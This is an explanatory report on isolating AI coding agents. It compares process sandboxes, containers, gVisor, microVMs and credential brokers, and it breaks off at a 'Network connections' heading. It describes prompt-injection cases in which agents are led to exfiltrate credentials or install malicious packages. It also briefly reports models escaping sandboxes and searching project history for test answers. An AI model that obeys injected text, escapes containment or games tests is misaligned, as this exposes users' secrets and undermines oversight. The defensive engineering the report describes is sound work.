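# Sandboxing and isolating AI execution environments against untrusted inputs

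## What an AI execution environment is and which inputs it cannot trust

Sandboxing means running a program inside an enclosure that limits which files it can open, which network addresses it can contact and how much memory it can use. Security engineers have long used sandboxes for software they do not trust, such as code from web pages and suspected viruses. Developers now apply the same technique to artificial intelligence because language models run commands, edit files, install software and call online services, often just after reading material that a stranger wrote.

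An AI execution environment is the machine, files, network connections and permissions that a model's code and tool calls run with. It becomes a sandbox when isolation boundaries surround it. An isolation boundary is a point where a mechanism outside the isolated program allows or refuses the program's requests. That mechanism may be in the kernel (the core of the operating system), the software that runs a virtual machine, or a network filter. Containment is the broader aim of limiting what an AI system can affect, and it also covers credentials and working procedures.

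### The parts of an agent system

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes it text and carries out the actions it requests. The harness does this through tools, which are functions it offers to the model, such as a web search or a shell (the program that accepts typed commands for the operating system). In OpenAI's system for developers, for example, the model only proposes shell commands, and a separate orchestrator runs them and returns the results.

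An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its working definition that people check the system much less often than it acts. Most of an agent's commands therefore run before anyone has looked at them.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns a request into a command. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt from the list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the user's standing instructions, the current folder and, last, the request. The model answers with a structured tool call that names the shell and a command to print the README. The harness runs that command as a process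 on the user's computer, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

After the first cycle, the README's text is in the same prompt as the user's request. It stays there because each new prompt contains the whole previous one, until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a compressed version. A hostile sentence that the agent read early in a task can therefore affect a much later command. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Users can add other tools through MCP servers, which connect Codex to outside programs and services, and Bolin notes that these tools have to enforce their own limits.

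### Inputs that an attacker may have written

Untrusted input is any text, code, package, model file, dataset or setting whose author the operator has no reason to trust. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes two risks in any outside resource: code that runs on the machine and text that steers the model. The usual audit of software dependencies (fixing versions, verifying signatures, reading the source) addresses only the first risk.

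| Input | What it can do as code on the machine | What it can do as text in the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, emails, documents | Usually little, unless the agent downloads and runs something | Carry instructions, some of them invisible to a human reader |
| Repositories | Run build scripts, tests and automatic start-up commands | Steer the agent through documentation, comments and instruction files |
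| Software packages | Run during installation and whenever the program uses them | Steer the agent through documentation and error messages |
| Code the model wrote | Do anything the environment permits, by mistake or after an injection | Return output that shapes the next step |
| Model files | Run code on loading, in some file formats | Supply a model that someone has altered to misbehave |
| Datasets | Run code if the loading software executes bundled scripts | Place instructions in retrieved records, or a hidden trigger in training data |
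| A prompt the user was tricked into pasting | Start whatever commands the model then requests | Arrive with the user's own authority |

A repository can do harm before the model has read any of it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user consented to anything. In the most direct case, a settings file in a repository defined a command that would run automatically, and Claude Code read the file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The fix was to delay reading a project's settings until the user had answered.

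Instruction files work through the model instead. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers leave standing guidance. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes a case that the security firm Forever Security published in October 2026. The firm found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder, with an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. The firm stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not establish how the file had got there. In its own tests, similar files took control of both Codex and Claude Code. The case rests on one company's account, but the route is familiar. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects, could lead coding agents to access sensitive data using the developer's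 permissions.

A pasted prompt is harder to classify because the legitimate user supplies it. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that detect departures from the user's instructions could not catch this, because the user had entered the prompt.

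Datasets get less scrutiny than the other inputs. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 78 papers and labels training data and retrieval databases (stores of documents that a system searches before answering) as only partly trusted. Most of the research it reviews treats both as safe, although some of the attacks it catalogues start there.

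Inputs can cause harm without an attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin list a stale file as a risky source alongside a hostile email or web page, and note that harm can be accidental. Out-of-date instructions for clearing a database can do as much damage as malicious ones.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This is indirect injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that it will later process. In direct injection,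 the hostile text arrives through the user's own channel.

Definitions of prompt injection differ on who counts as the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* counts only a third party, someone other than the user or the AI, while Wang and colleagues also count malicious users. The pasted prompt fits both definitions because a third party wrote it and the user delivered it.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that the comparison misleads people into expecting a similar fix for language models. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one,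 and no rule in that process treats some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

Developers label the parts of a prompt as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and train models to give the labels different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal states reflect these labels. They wrapped identical web text in each of five labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those internal states, to recognise which label a token carried. They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening. It identified passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning as the model's own reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The style overrode the label, and anyone can imitate a style,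 even though the operator controls the labels. The degree of role confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

In a later study, *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models identically worded commands, sometimes as requests to carry out and sometimes as part of a note to summarise. A probe could tell the two uses apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role. The distinction therefore exists inside these models, but it does not reliably govern what they do. One of them still followed injected commands in 46% of a controlled set of tests. When the researchers altered the internal signal for role, the choice of tool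 did not change in the earlier layers they tested and changed strongly only in later ones. These results are compatible with the earlier study because the researchers did not disguise the note as the user's voice in the controlled prompts they used to read the signal, whereas an attacker would.

Training has made simple attacks much less effective, but attacks change too. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories, which leaves no telltale phrase for a filter to catch. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies, treats prompt injection as a weakness that every agent inherits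 from its underlying language model.

David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after a known class of flaw in which a privileged program acts for someone who lacks the privilege. He concludes that a designer should assume a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. If the organisation cannot tolerate that, the tools are too powerful for the task.

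### Three sources of risk and one boundary

A system's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has if it were compromised or made a mistake. Anthropic distinguishes this from the likelihood of a failure, and reports that better training and safeguards have made failures rarer while the blast radius has grown. Its developers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

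Anthropic traces failures to three sources: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse can be malicious or careless, as when someone runs a destructive command without understanding it. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. For example, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. External attackers use prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the harness and network.

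One boundary can protect against careless users, inventive models and hostile web pages because it acts on a request regardless of the reason behind it. For example, if a password is never placed in the sandbox, none of the three can leak it from there. Measures that work on the model's judgement need a separate answer for each case, and the pasted prompt shows how one of them can fail even when the model correctly identifies what its user is asking for. However, a boundary only prevents harm that has to cross it, so an agent can still ruin the files inside its own workspace. It also offers little protection against careless users who have the authority to switch it off.

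### Least privilege and the confinement problem

Both ideas behind this approach appear in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection. The first idea, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error, so applying it doesn't require knowing who might attack. The second is that access should be refused unless explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because nobody knows exactly what an open-ended task will require until the agent is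 partway through it.

Two years earlier, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, had asked how a customer could run a borrowed program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking unauthorised access does not solve this, since the program needs the data to do its work. Lampson listed ways the data could leak, including stored files, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and "covert channels" never meant to carry information, such as variations in how heavily the program loads the machine. Total isolation would close them all, but he judged it impractical because a useful program has to call on others, each of which must then be either trustworthy or confined too. He also observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence. Anthropic reports the same difficulty with agents, since the log shows only a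 successful, authorised request after an injection has made an agent send data out.

### A bug fix with no isolation

This report uses one example to compare methods of isolation. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository. One page of the project's documentation contains a hostile instruction, worded like a routine setup note, that tells AI tools to collect credentials and send them to an outside server. The developer has never read that page. The agent opens it to learn how the program should behave, and the harness adds the page's text to the prompt alongside the developer's request.

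With no isolation, the harness runs every command under the developer's own account. The agent can then reach whatever the developer can:

- The repository, including its history and any uncommitted work, of which there may be no other copy.
- The rest of the developer's files: other projects, private documents, browser data, and the keys and tokens that programs keep on disk for logging in to servers and cloud services.
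- Any address on the internet, and any internal company system that accepts connections from the developer's machine.
- Accounts with a saved login. On a code-hosting service or package registry the agent could publish altered code to other people, and with a cloud provider it could delete data or run up a bill.
- Later sessions, through start-up scripts and the memory or instruction files that an agent reloads each time it starts.

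The bug fix requires only the repository, the tools to build and test the program, and perhaps access to a package registry. Even if the environment allowed nothing else, the agent would have to be able to change the code, so the hostile page could still influence what the agent writes.

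## Isolating code from the machine that runs it

A running program can calculate and change its own memory, but it depends on the kernel for almost everything else. To open a file, contact a server or start another program, it makes a system call. The program puts a number that identifies the request, along with any arguments, where the kernel will read them. It then executes an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel's privileged mode. The kernel carries out or refuses the request, then returns control to the program.

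Suppose the hostile page in the bug-fix example leads the agent to run a command that reads the developer's cloud credentials. The command makes a system call to open the credentials file, giving its path. Without isolation, the kernel finds the file, confirms that the command runs under the account that owns it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses in later requests to read the contents. The kernel checks only the account, so it opens the file even though a stranger wrote the instruction.

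A process sandbox, a container, a user-space kernel and a microVM would each handle this request differently. They also have different trusted computing bases, meaning the components that must all work correctly for a boundary to hold.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox leaves the program running on the developer's own system and has the kernel apply extra rules to it. Linux offers several mechanisms, which tools often combine:

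- A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. It can block a call by its number or by simple numeric arguments. It cannot distinguish the project's source code from the credentials, because a path reaches the kernel as an address in memory, which the filter cannot follow.
- Namespaces give a process its own version of a kernel resource, such as the list of running processes, the network interfaces or the tree of folders.
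- Landlock restricts a process to certain folders and, in newer versions, to certain network ports.

Bubblewrap, a small launcher for Linux, uses namespaces to build a folder tree containing only what its user chose to include. When the agent's command tries to open the credentials, the kernel looks for the path in that tree and reports that no such file exists. Under Landlock, the path still leads to the file, but the kernel denies access. Seatbelt, Apple's mechanism for macOS, also attaches a policy to the process, and the kernel checks the process's operations against it.

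In every case the host's kernel makes the decision. The refusal holds only if the launcher applied the rules before the untrusted code started, the rules cover the file, and the kernel has no exploitable flaw in the system calls still available. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for agents' commands that combines Landlock with seccomp. They trust the kernel and exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. Sandlock holds each new process back until its supervisor is ready, and it does not start on a kernel too old to enforce its rules.

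Sandlock can judge some system calls only while the program runs, because the decision depends on information such as the address the program is about to contact. It pauses these calls and passes them to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it only approved the call, the kernel would read the address from the program's memory again, and another part of the program might have changed it since the check.

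A sandbox rule can work as intended and still allow more access than the task needs. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as allowing reads, limiting writes to the workspace and denying network access by default. Under that policy, the kernel would let sandboxed code read a credentials file, and the network rule would have to stop that code from sending the contents out.

### Containers

A container combines namespaces with control groups, which limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use. It usually adds a seccomp filter and an image, a packaged set of files containing the program and its libraries. When the agent's command requests the credentials file from inside a container, the host's kernel looks for it among the image's files and any host folders the operator has attached. If the file is in neither place, the request fails.

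As in a process sandbox, the kernel decides what a program in a container may do, but the trusted computing base is slightly larger because it also includes the software that sets up the container. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can give a program in one container control of the host and every other container there. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), recommends a stronger boundary for generated code.

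Operators can reduce the exposure by blocking system calls, but software that needs those calls then stops working. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the Amazon Web Services (AWS) paper on its microVM software, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls. It cites earlier research which found that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. A coding agent is likely to need a broad set, since it may run many different compilers, tests and packages.

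Containers can also affect one another without any flaw in the kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested one program's use of memory while seven others loaded the same machine. Ordinary containers slowed down as the load increased because they shared the kernel's internal locks. Firecracker microVMs did not slow one another after start-up because each had already obtained its memory from the host. This interference is mainly a performance problem, but a program could also use it as one of Lampson's covert channels.

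AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, originally used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer, but virtual machines to separate customers from each other. In published tests, frontier models have escaped some weakly configured containers.

### User-space kernels

A user-space kernel sits between the sandboxed program and the host's kernel but runs as an ordinary program, without the host kernel's privileges. The main example is gVisor, open-source software that Google developed. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry handles every system call from the sandboxed program and never passes one straight through to the host.

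The Sentry can handle some calls without the host. If a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table of processes that exist only inside the sandbox. Opening a file can involve a second component, the Gofer, which gVisor's *Security Model* describes as the manager of the container's file system. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry determines which file the path refers to within the sandbox. If the file is on the host, the Sentry requests it from the Gofer, which returns a descriptor that the Sentry uses to read the file for the program. The credentials are outside the folders that the operator attached, so the Gofer returns no descriptor for them.

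That refusal holds only if the Sentry and the Gofer work correctly and the operator has attached the right folders. In its stricter configuration, the Sentry cannot open host files itself, although a setting called directfs relaxes this. The Sentry also runs behind its own seccomp filter and namespaces. An attacker who took control of it would therefore still need a flaw in the host's kernel to escape, and that kernel shares no code with the Sentry. These protections are absent if a fault in the container software starts the program without gVisor.

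A program running in gVisor can use only the kernel features that gVisor's developers have reimplemented, and they deliberately omit many specialised ones. gVisor also slows system calls by intercepting them. In gVisor's 2021 account of its use at the Chinese company Ant, interception added about 800 nanoseconds to each call, compared with about 70 for a native call. Interception doesn't slow calculation, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor.

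The slowdown from gVisor depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents in a healthcare setting, gVisor added 20 to 40% to the time needed to read files in sequence and 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection. Neither delay mattered much, because each model response took between half a second and three seconds. The slowdown would probably be noticeable for an agent that repeatedly compiles a large project, which involves many more file requests.

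Older benchmarks of gVisor may overstate its performance overhead. Junior (2026) asked in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* why new measurements did not match the official guide, and a gVisor developer replied that the guide was about six years old. The project has since adopted a faster method of intercepting system calls.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine gives a program what appears to be a whole computer, with its own kernel. Modern processors support this with a guest mode, in which the guest's kernel runs directly on the hardware but can access only the memory assigned to it. When the guest needs something from outside, the processor leaves guest mode and control passes to the host. On Linux, part of the host's kernel called KVM manages these switches, and a separate program, the virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as disks and network cards.

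A microVM keeps this structure but removes most of the emulated devices. Firecracker emulates only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor, emulates more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with QEMU's 1.4 million. Both also depend on KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines to the host's kernel.

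When the agent's command tries to open the credentials inside a Firecracker microVM, the guest's kernel handles the system call. It searches a file system on the virtual disk, finds nothing at that path and returns an error. The host receives at most requests to read numbered blocks of the virtual disk, without file names. Agache and colleagues chose blocks over shared host folders because file-system code is large and complex, and they wanted to keep the guest away from the host's copy.

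A program that took over the guest's kernel could read everything on the virtual disk, but not the developer's credentials, which were never stored there. To reach the host, it would need to exploit a flaw in the processor's virtualisation features, KVM, Firecracker or the parts of the host's kernel that they use. AWS adds a second barrier by running each Firecracker process in its own sandbox, with a seccomp filter that permits only 24 system calls and 30 device commands.

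Developers often want an agent's edits to appear immediately in their own editor, which a separate virtual disk does not allow. Sandboxes for personal computers commonly share a host folder with the guest instead, as *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) found when comparing such products for the Mac. The agent can then reach anything in the shared folder, and the code that shares it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

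### Comparing cost and strength

van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, tested containers, gVisor and Firecracker on one machine, with no product of their own in the comparison. Their start-up times appear in the table alongside the Firecracker designers' own figure. They did not test process sandboxes. The figure for bubblewrap comes from Wang and Zheng, who were comparing it with their own tool, so it is only a rough guide.

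| Boundary | Trusted computing base | Start-up time | Memory cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, the launcher and its rules | About 30 ms for bubblewrap (2026) | No second kernel | Runs the tools already on the machine, unless a rule blocks something they need |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container software and its settings | About 100 ms for Docker (2021) | No second kernel | Runs most Linux software, but stricter filters break more of it |
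| gVisor | The Sentry and Gofer; an escape also requires a flaw in the host's kernel | About 190 ms (2021) | A small, mostly fixed amount for each sandbox | Runs software that needs only the features gVisor reimplements |
| Firecracker microVM | The processor's virtualisation, KVM, Firecracker and the host functions they use | Under 125 ms by the designers' measure (2020); about 350 ms in the independent test (2021) | About 3 MB for the monitor (2020), plus the guest's own kernel and memory | Runs nearly all Linux software, except where it needs special hardware |

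The two Firecracker figures cover different intervals. Agache and colleagues stopped timing when the guest's kernel started its first process. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer timed everything from Firecracker's launch to its exit, including shutdown, which they found added only 1 or 2%. They argued that the designers' best result, for a microVM configured in advance, left out necessary work. The longer interval is a better estimate of how long a user will wait.

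Operators can hide much of the startup delay by keeping spare microVMs running. The average number of spares needed equals the rate at which the service creates microVMs multiplied by the time each takes to start. A service that creates eight microVMs a second needs one spare if each takes 125 milliseconds to start, and about three if each takes 350 milliseconds.

Loading software can take far longer than starting any of these boundaries. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had none of the container's files. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. When they restored a saved copy of a program's memory with one of the packages already loaded, the sandbox was ready in less than half a second. For an agent that needs large packages, choosing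 a weaker boundary to save 200 milliseconds would make little difference. The choice matters more for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox.

Firecracker's 3 MB memory figure also understates the memory needed to host an agent, because it covers only the monitor and the guest holds its own memory throughout the task. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, observed that an agent is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then needs a burst of memory when it runs a tool. The host often cannot recover that memory after the tool finishes. Their system signals to the host which memory it can take back, and it reduced the total held by 34 to 45% across six tasks, depending on the coding agent. The agents' software took 1 to 5% longer to run.

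Comparing the strength of isolation is harder. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer recorded which host kernel functions each platform used under the same workloads, giving more weight to functions that attackers were more likely to exploit. On that measure, Firecracker exposed the most of the host's kernel and gVisor exposed more than ordinary containers did, although the designers of both present them as stronger boundaries than containers.

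However, the number of functions doesn't reflect who controls the requests that reach them. A hostile program in a container chooses its own system calls and arguments, while one in a microVM can influence the host only through Firecracker and KVM. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer acknowledge that their measure misses these additional layers. Agache and colleagues also cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which is mostly the code that Firecracker relies on. Another study they cite found that virtual machines used fewer host functions than programs running directly on the host, so studies also disagree about the count itself.

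None of these studies measured how often attackers escape from each kind of boundary, so the case for microVMs rests on their design. That design is a good reason to prefer them to containers, because an attacker in a microVM must get through additional components to reach the same host kernel. It is less clear that microVMs are better than the other alternatives. gVisor's documentation warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself, since the code that imitates devices can be complex and have flaws too. Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, leaves open whether it is stronger than Seatbelt, because he says that depends on the attacker one has in mind.

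None of the four approaches closes side channels, which let one program infer another's data from effects such as the timing of shared hardware. To limit them, AWS turns off a feature that lets two programs share a processor core at once, avoids sharing memory between guests and recommends particular hardware. It leaves attacks that use power consumption or temperature to other parts of the system.

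### Graphics processors

A program uses a graphics processor (GPU) through a driver, a large piece of software that normally runs in the host's kernel. The program sends the driver specialised commands that vary by device. A general system-call filter is poorly suited to separating safe commands from harmful ones, and a user-space kernel cannot easily reimplement the hardware that executes them.

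gVisor makes an exception for GPUs. According to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, it relays driver operations to the drivers in the host's kernel, with nearly the speed of direct use. This makes GPU programs practical, but it also brings the host's driver back into the trusted computing base. A program that could otherwise reach the host only through a small set of ordinary requests can now send work to a complex driver, where a flaw could expose the host.

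Firecracker's designers avoided the problem by removing the GPU driver from the code they started with. An early AWS post said that Firecracker supported neither accelerators nor passthrough, the direct assignment of a physical device to a guest. Other virtual machines offer passthrough, which lets the guest use its own driver instead of the host's. But a GPU can read and write the machine's memory directly, so the host must also use hardware that restricts which memory the GPU can reach. When several customers share one GPU, the driver and the device have to keep their data apart, and the operator has to clear the GPU's memory before another customer uses it.

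Many agents do not need a GPU in their sandbox. In the hosted systems that Wu and colleagues describe, the model runs in a separate service, and the microVM contains only the harness, the workspace and the tools, which are all the bug fix needs. Needing a GPU in the sandbox becomes a difficulty when the agent's task is itself to train or run a model, as in machine-learning research.

### Confidential computing

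Confidential computing protects code and data from the machine that runs them, the reverse of what the boundaries above do. The processor encrypts or otherwise shields a virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and the software managing the virtual machines cannot read it. A company could use this to run a valuable model on rented servers without revealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the servers' owner.

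*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses Intel's version, TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that extends the protection to the model's calculations. The hardware also provides attestation. It measures the code and starting data that a virtual machine has loaded, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one to confirm which software started, provided they trust the manufacturer and the hardware. The paper excludes attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine.

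Attestation of the starting state does not show what an agent will read or do afterwards. If the bug-fixing agent ran in a confidential virtual machine with the developer's credentials inside, the hostile page could still lead the agent to send them out, while the hardware correctly reported that the approved software was running. The misuse could even be harder to notice, because the host cannot see inside the virtual machine.

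Duddu and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares each action with a list of permitted tool calls and system calls, prepared before the task begins. Their system blocks actions outside the list and keeps a signed record of its decisions, which outside parties such as regulators can verify. The attestations increased running time by less than 1%. The monitor provides most of the protection against prompt injection, and the confidential hardware prevents the machine's operator from secretly altering the monitor or its record.

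### What developers and cloud providers use

Anthropic isolates code differently in different products. On claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, with files that last only for the session. The container is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers separate from one another. Claude Code runs on the user's machine and uses Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, while Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers reported that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software had been dependable, but that a network component they had built themselves had failed.

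Other developers of coding agents have chosen lightweight sandboxes for personal computers. Prasakis broadly groups the built-in sandboxes of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build with Claude Code's, because they all rely on restrictions in the operating system or programming language and do not add a separate kernel. These sandboxes start quickly, need no administrator rights and let the agent use the tools already installed. A developer's machine also usually has no other customers to protect.

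Separate products offer stronger isolation. Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes, including his own, and 12 of them rely on a separate kernel. One of the 12 is Docker Sandboxes, which puts each agent in a microVM. Ordinary Docker containers on a Mac also run inside a Linux virtual machine, because macOS has no Linux kernel for them to share. A program that broke out of such a container would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach macOS.

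Cloud providers have more reason to use a separate kernel because strangers' code runs side by side on their machines. AWS has used Firecracker in Lambda since 2018 and also uses it in Fargate, its service for running containers. Wu and colleagues report that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, and the sandbox company E2B give each agent its own microVM. The Stack reports that OpenAI also chose microVMs for its agent sandboxes. Google's serverless platform ran on gVisor in 2019, according to *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

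Organisations that run their own servers can choose between the two approaches. The Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox extension manages isolated environments for generated code and can keep some ready. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends pairing these environments with either gVisor or Kata Containers, which puts each group of containers in a small virtual machine. It also advises operators to discard each sandbox at the end of a session, so that nothing one user's agent leaves behind can affect the next user.

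Many people use none of these boundaries. In an informal survey that Prasakis ran before building his sandbox, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a startup community and university forums, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

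## Limiting the files, credentials and network a sandbox can reach

An isolation boundary protects only what lies outside it. Suppose a developer runs an agent in a microVM that has a copy of their whole home folder, a cloud password and an open internet connection. A hostile web page can then get the agent to send the password out without attacking the microVM. The damage an attack can do therefore depends on which files, credentials and network connections the operator lets in.

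Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to switch on, lets commands read credential files by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands also inherit Claude Code's environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and that often include access tokens. The sandbox has no built-in list of secrets to hide, so users have to name each one.

The network limit then has to keep those secrets from leaving, but Anthropic warns that the network limit depends in turn on the file limits. Without file limits, a compromised agent could alter system files and gain network access.

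### Files

A mount attaches a folder on the host to the sandbox's file tree. The operator chooses the folder and what the sandbox may do there. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The bug fix needs write access to the repository, but an agent that only answers questions about the code could work with a read-only mount.

A read-only mount stops an agent from changing files, but the agent can still read and disclose them. Code folders often contain secrets, such as a database password in a settings file, and Anthropic advises operators to remove these before mounting the folder or to copy in only the source files the task needs. Banning deletion does not fully protect files either, because an agent that can write to a file can destroy its contents by overwriting them.

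A mount can expose more than the operator intended if it contains a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path. Software that checks the path before following the link will approve a location inside the permitted folder and then open something outside it. The fix is to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

Operators also choose how long the agent's changes last. A temporary file system held in memory disappears when the container stops. An overlay records changes in a separate layer, which someone can inspect before applying or discarding them. A persistent volume keeps all changes, so Anthropic recommends keeping it apart from sensitive folders. An overlay suits the bug fix because the developer's uncommitted work stays intact until they accept the agent's changes.

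Anything that persists after a session can carry a hostile instruction into the next one. If the documentation page causes the agent to save a note in an instruction file, the harness will load that note at the start of later sessions, even if the agent never opens the page again. Anthropic lists several places this can happen, including a product's memory, mounted workspaces and the stored state of scheduled agents. It expects developers will increasingly need classifiers that screen this stored material when a session starts.

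Destroying the sandbox removes only the state inside it. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, Cowork does not keep working files that Claude never gave the user. However, Claude's memory carries information between cloud tasks and ordinary chats, so malicious text that reached the memory could outlast the sandbox where the agent first read it. Cowork sessions that run locally do not use memory.

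A sandboxed command that can edit certain files might get its own code run outside the sandbox later. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to such files, including its own settings, shell start-up scripts and Git hooks, which the version-control program Git runs automatically. The block applies even inside folders where commands may otherwise write.

The sandbox's own disk needs similar protection. *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that some versions of the desktop app did not verify the contents of the disk image used to start Cowork's local virtual machine. They checked only that the file existed and had the right version marker. Someone who could already run code under the user's account could alter the image, and Cowork would use the altered image at every later start.

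### Credentials

An agent often needs to log in to something, even when the operator wants to keep passwords out of the sandbox. The operator can give the sandbox its own weaker credential, or have a program outside the sandbox log in for the agent.

Cowork's local virtual machine used the first method. The user's credentials stayed in the keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords, and the virtual machine received a session token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own login. Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, but a hostile instruction can lead the agent to use the token immediately, so its permissions matter more than its lifetime. For connections between its website and a copy of Claude Code on the user's machine, Anthropic issues several short-lived credentials, each for one purpose.

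The program that acts on the sandbox's behalf is called a broker. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic stores the user's GitHub credentials on its own servers and never puts them in the session's virtual machine, which holds only a short-lived session credential. To upload a change, the agent must send its request through a proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks the session credential, the repository and the branch (a separate line of changes within the repository). If they are acceptable, it attaches the real GitHub credential and forwards the request.

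In the bug-fix example, the agent could upload changes only to its current working branch. The hostile page might still lead it to put bad code there, but the agent could not alter the main branch or steal the GitHub credential.

Claude Code can also give local commands a placeholder instead of a secret. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value in outgoing requests, which it must decrypt first. If it cannot decrypt a request, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the secret is not exposed. The user can specify which hosts should receive the real value. Otherwise the proxy inserts it in requests to any permitted host, including hosts that do not need it.

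A broker keeps an attacker from copying a secret, but the attacker can still use the secret through the agent, because the broker authenticates any request that satisfies its rules, even one prompted by a hostile page. The rules therefore have to limit which operations the agent can perform. Anthropic gives the example that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

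### Network connections

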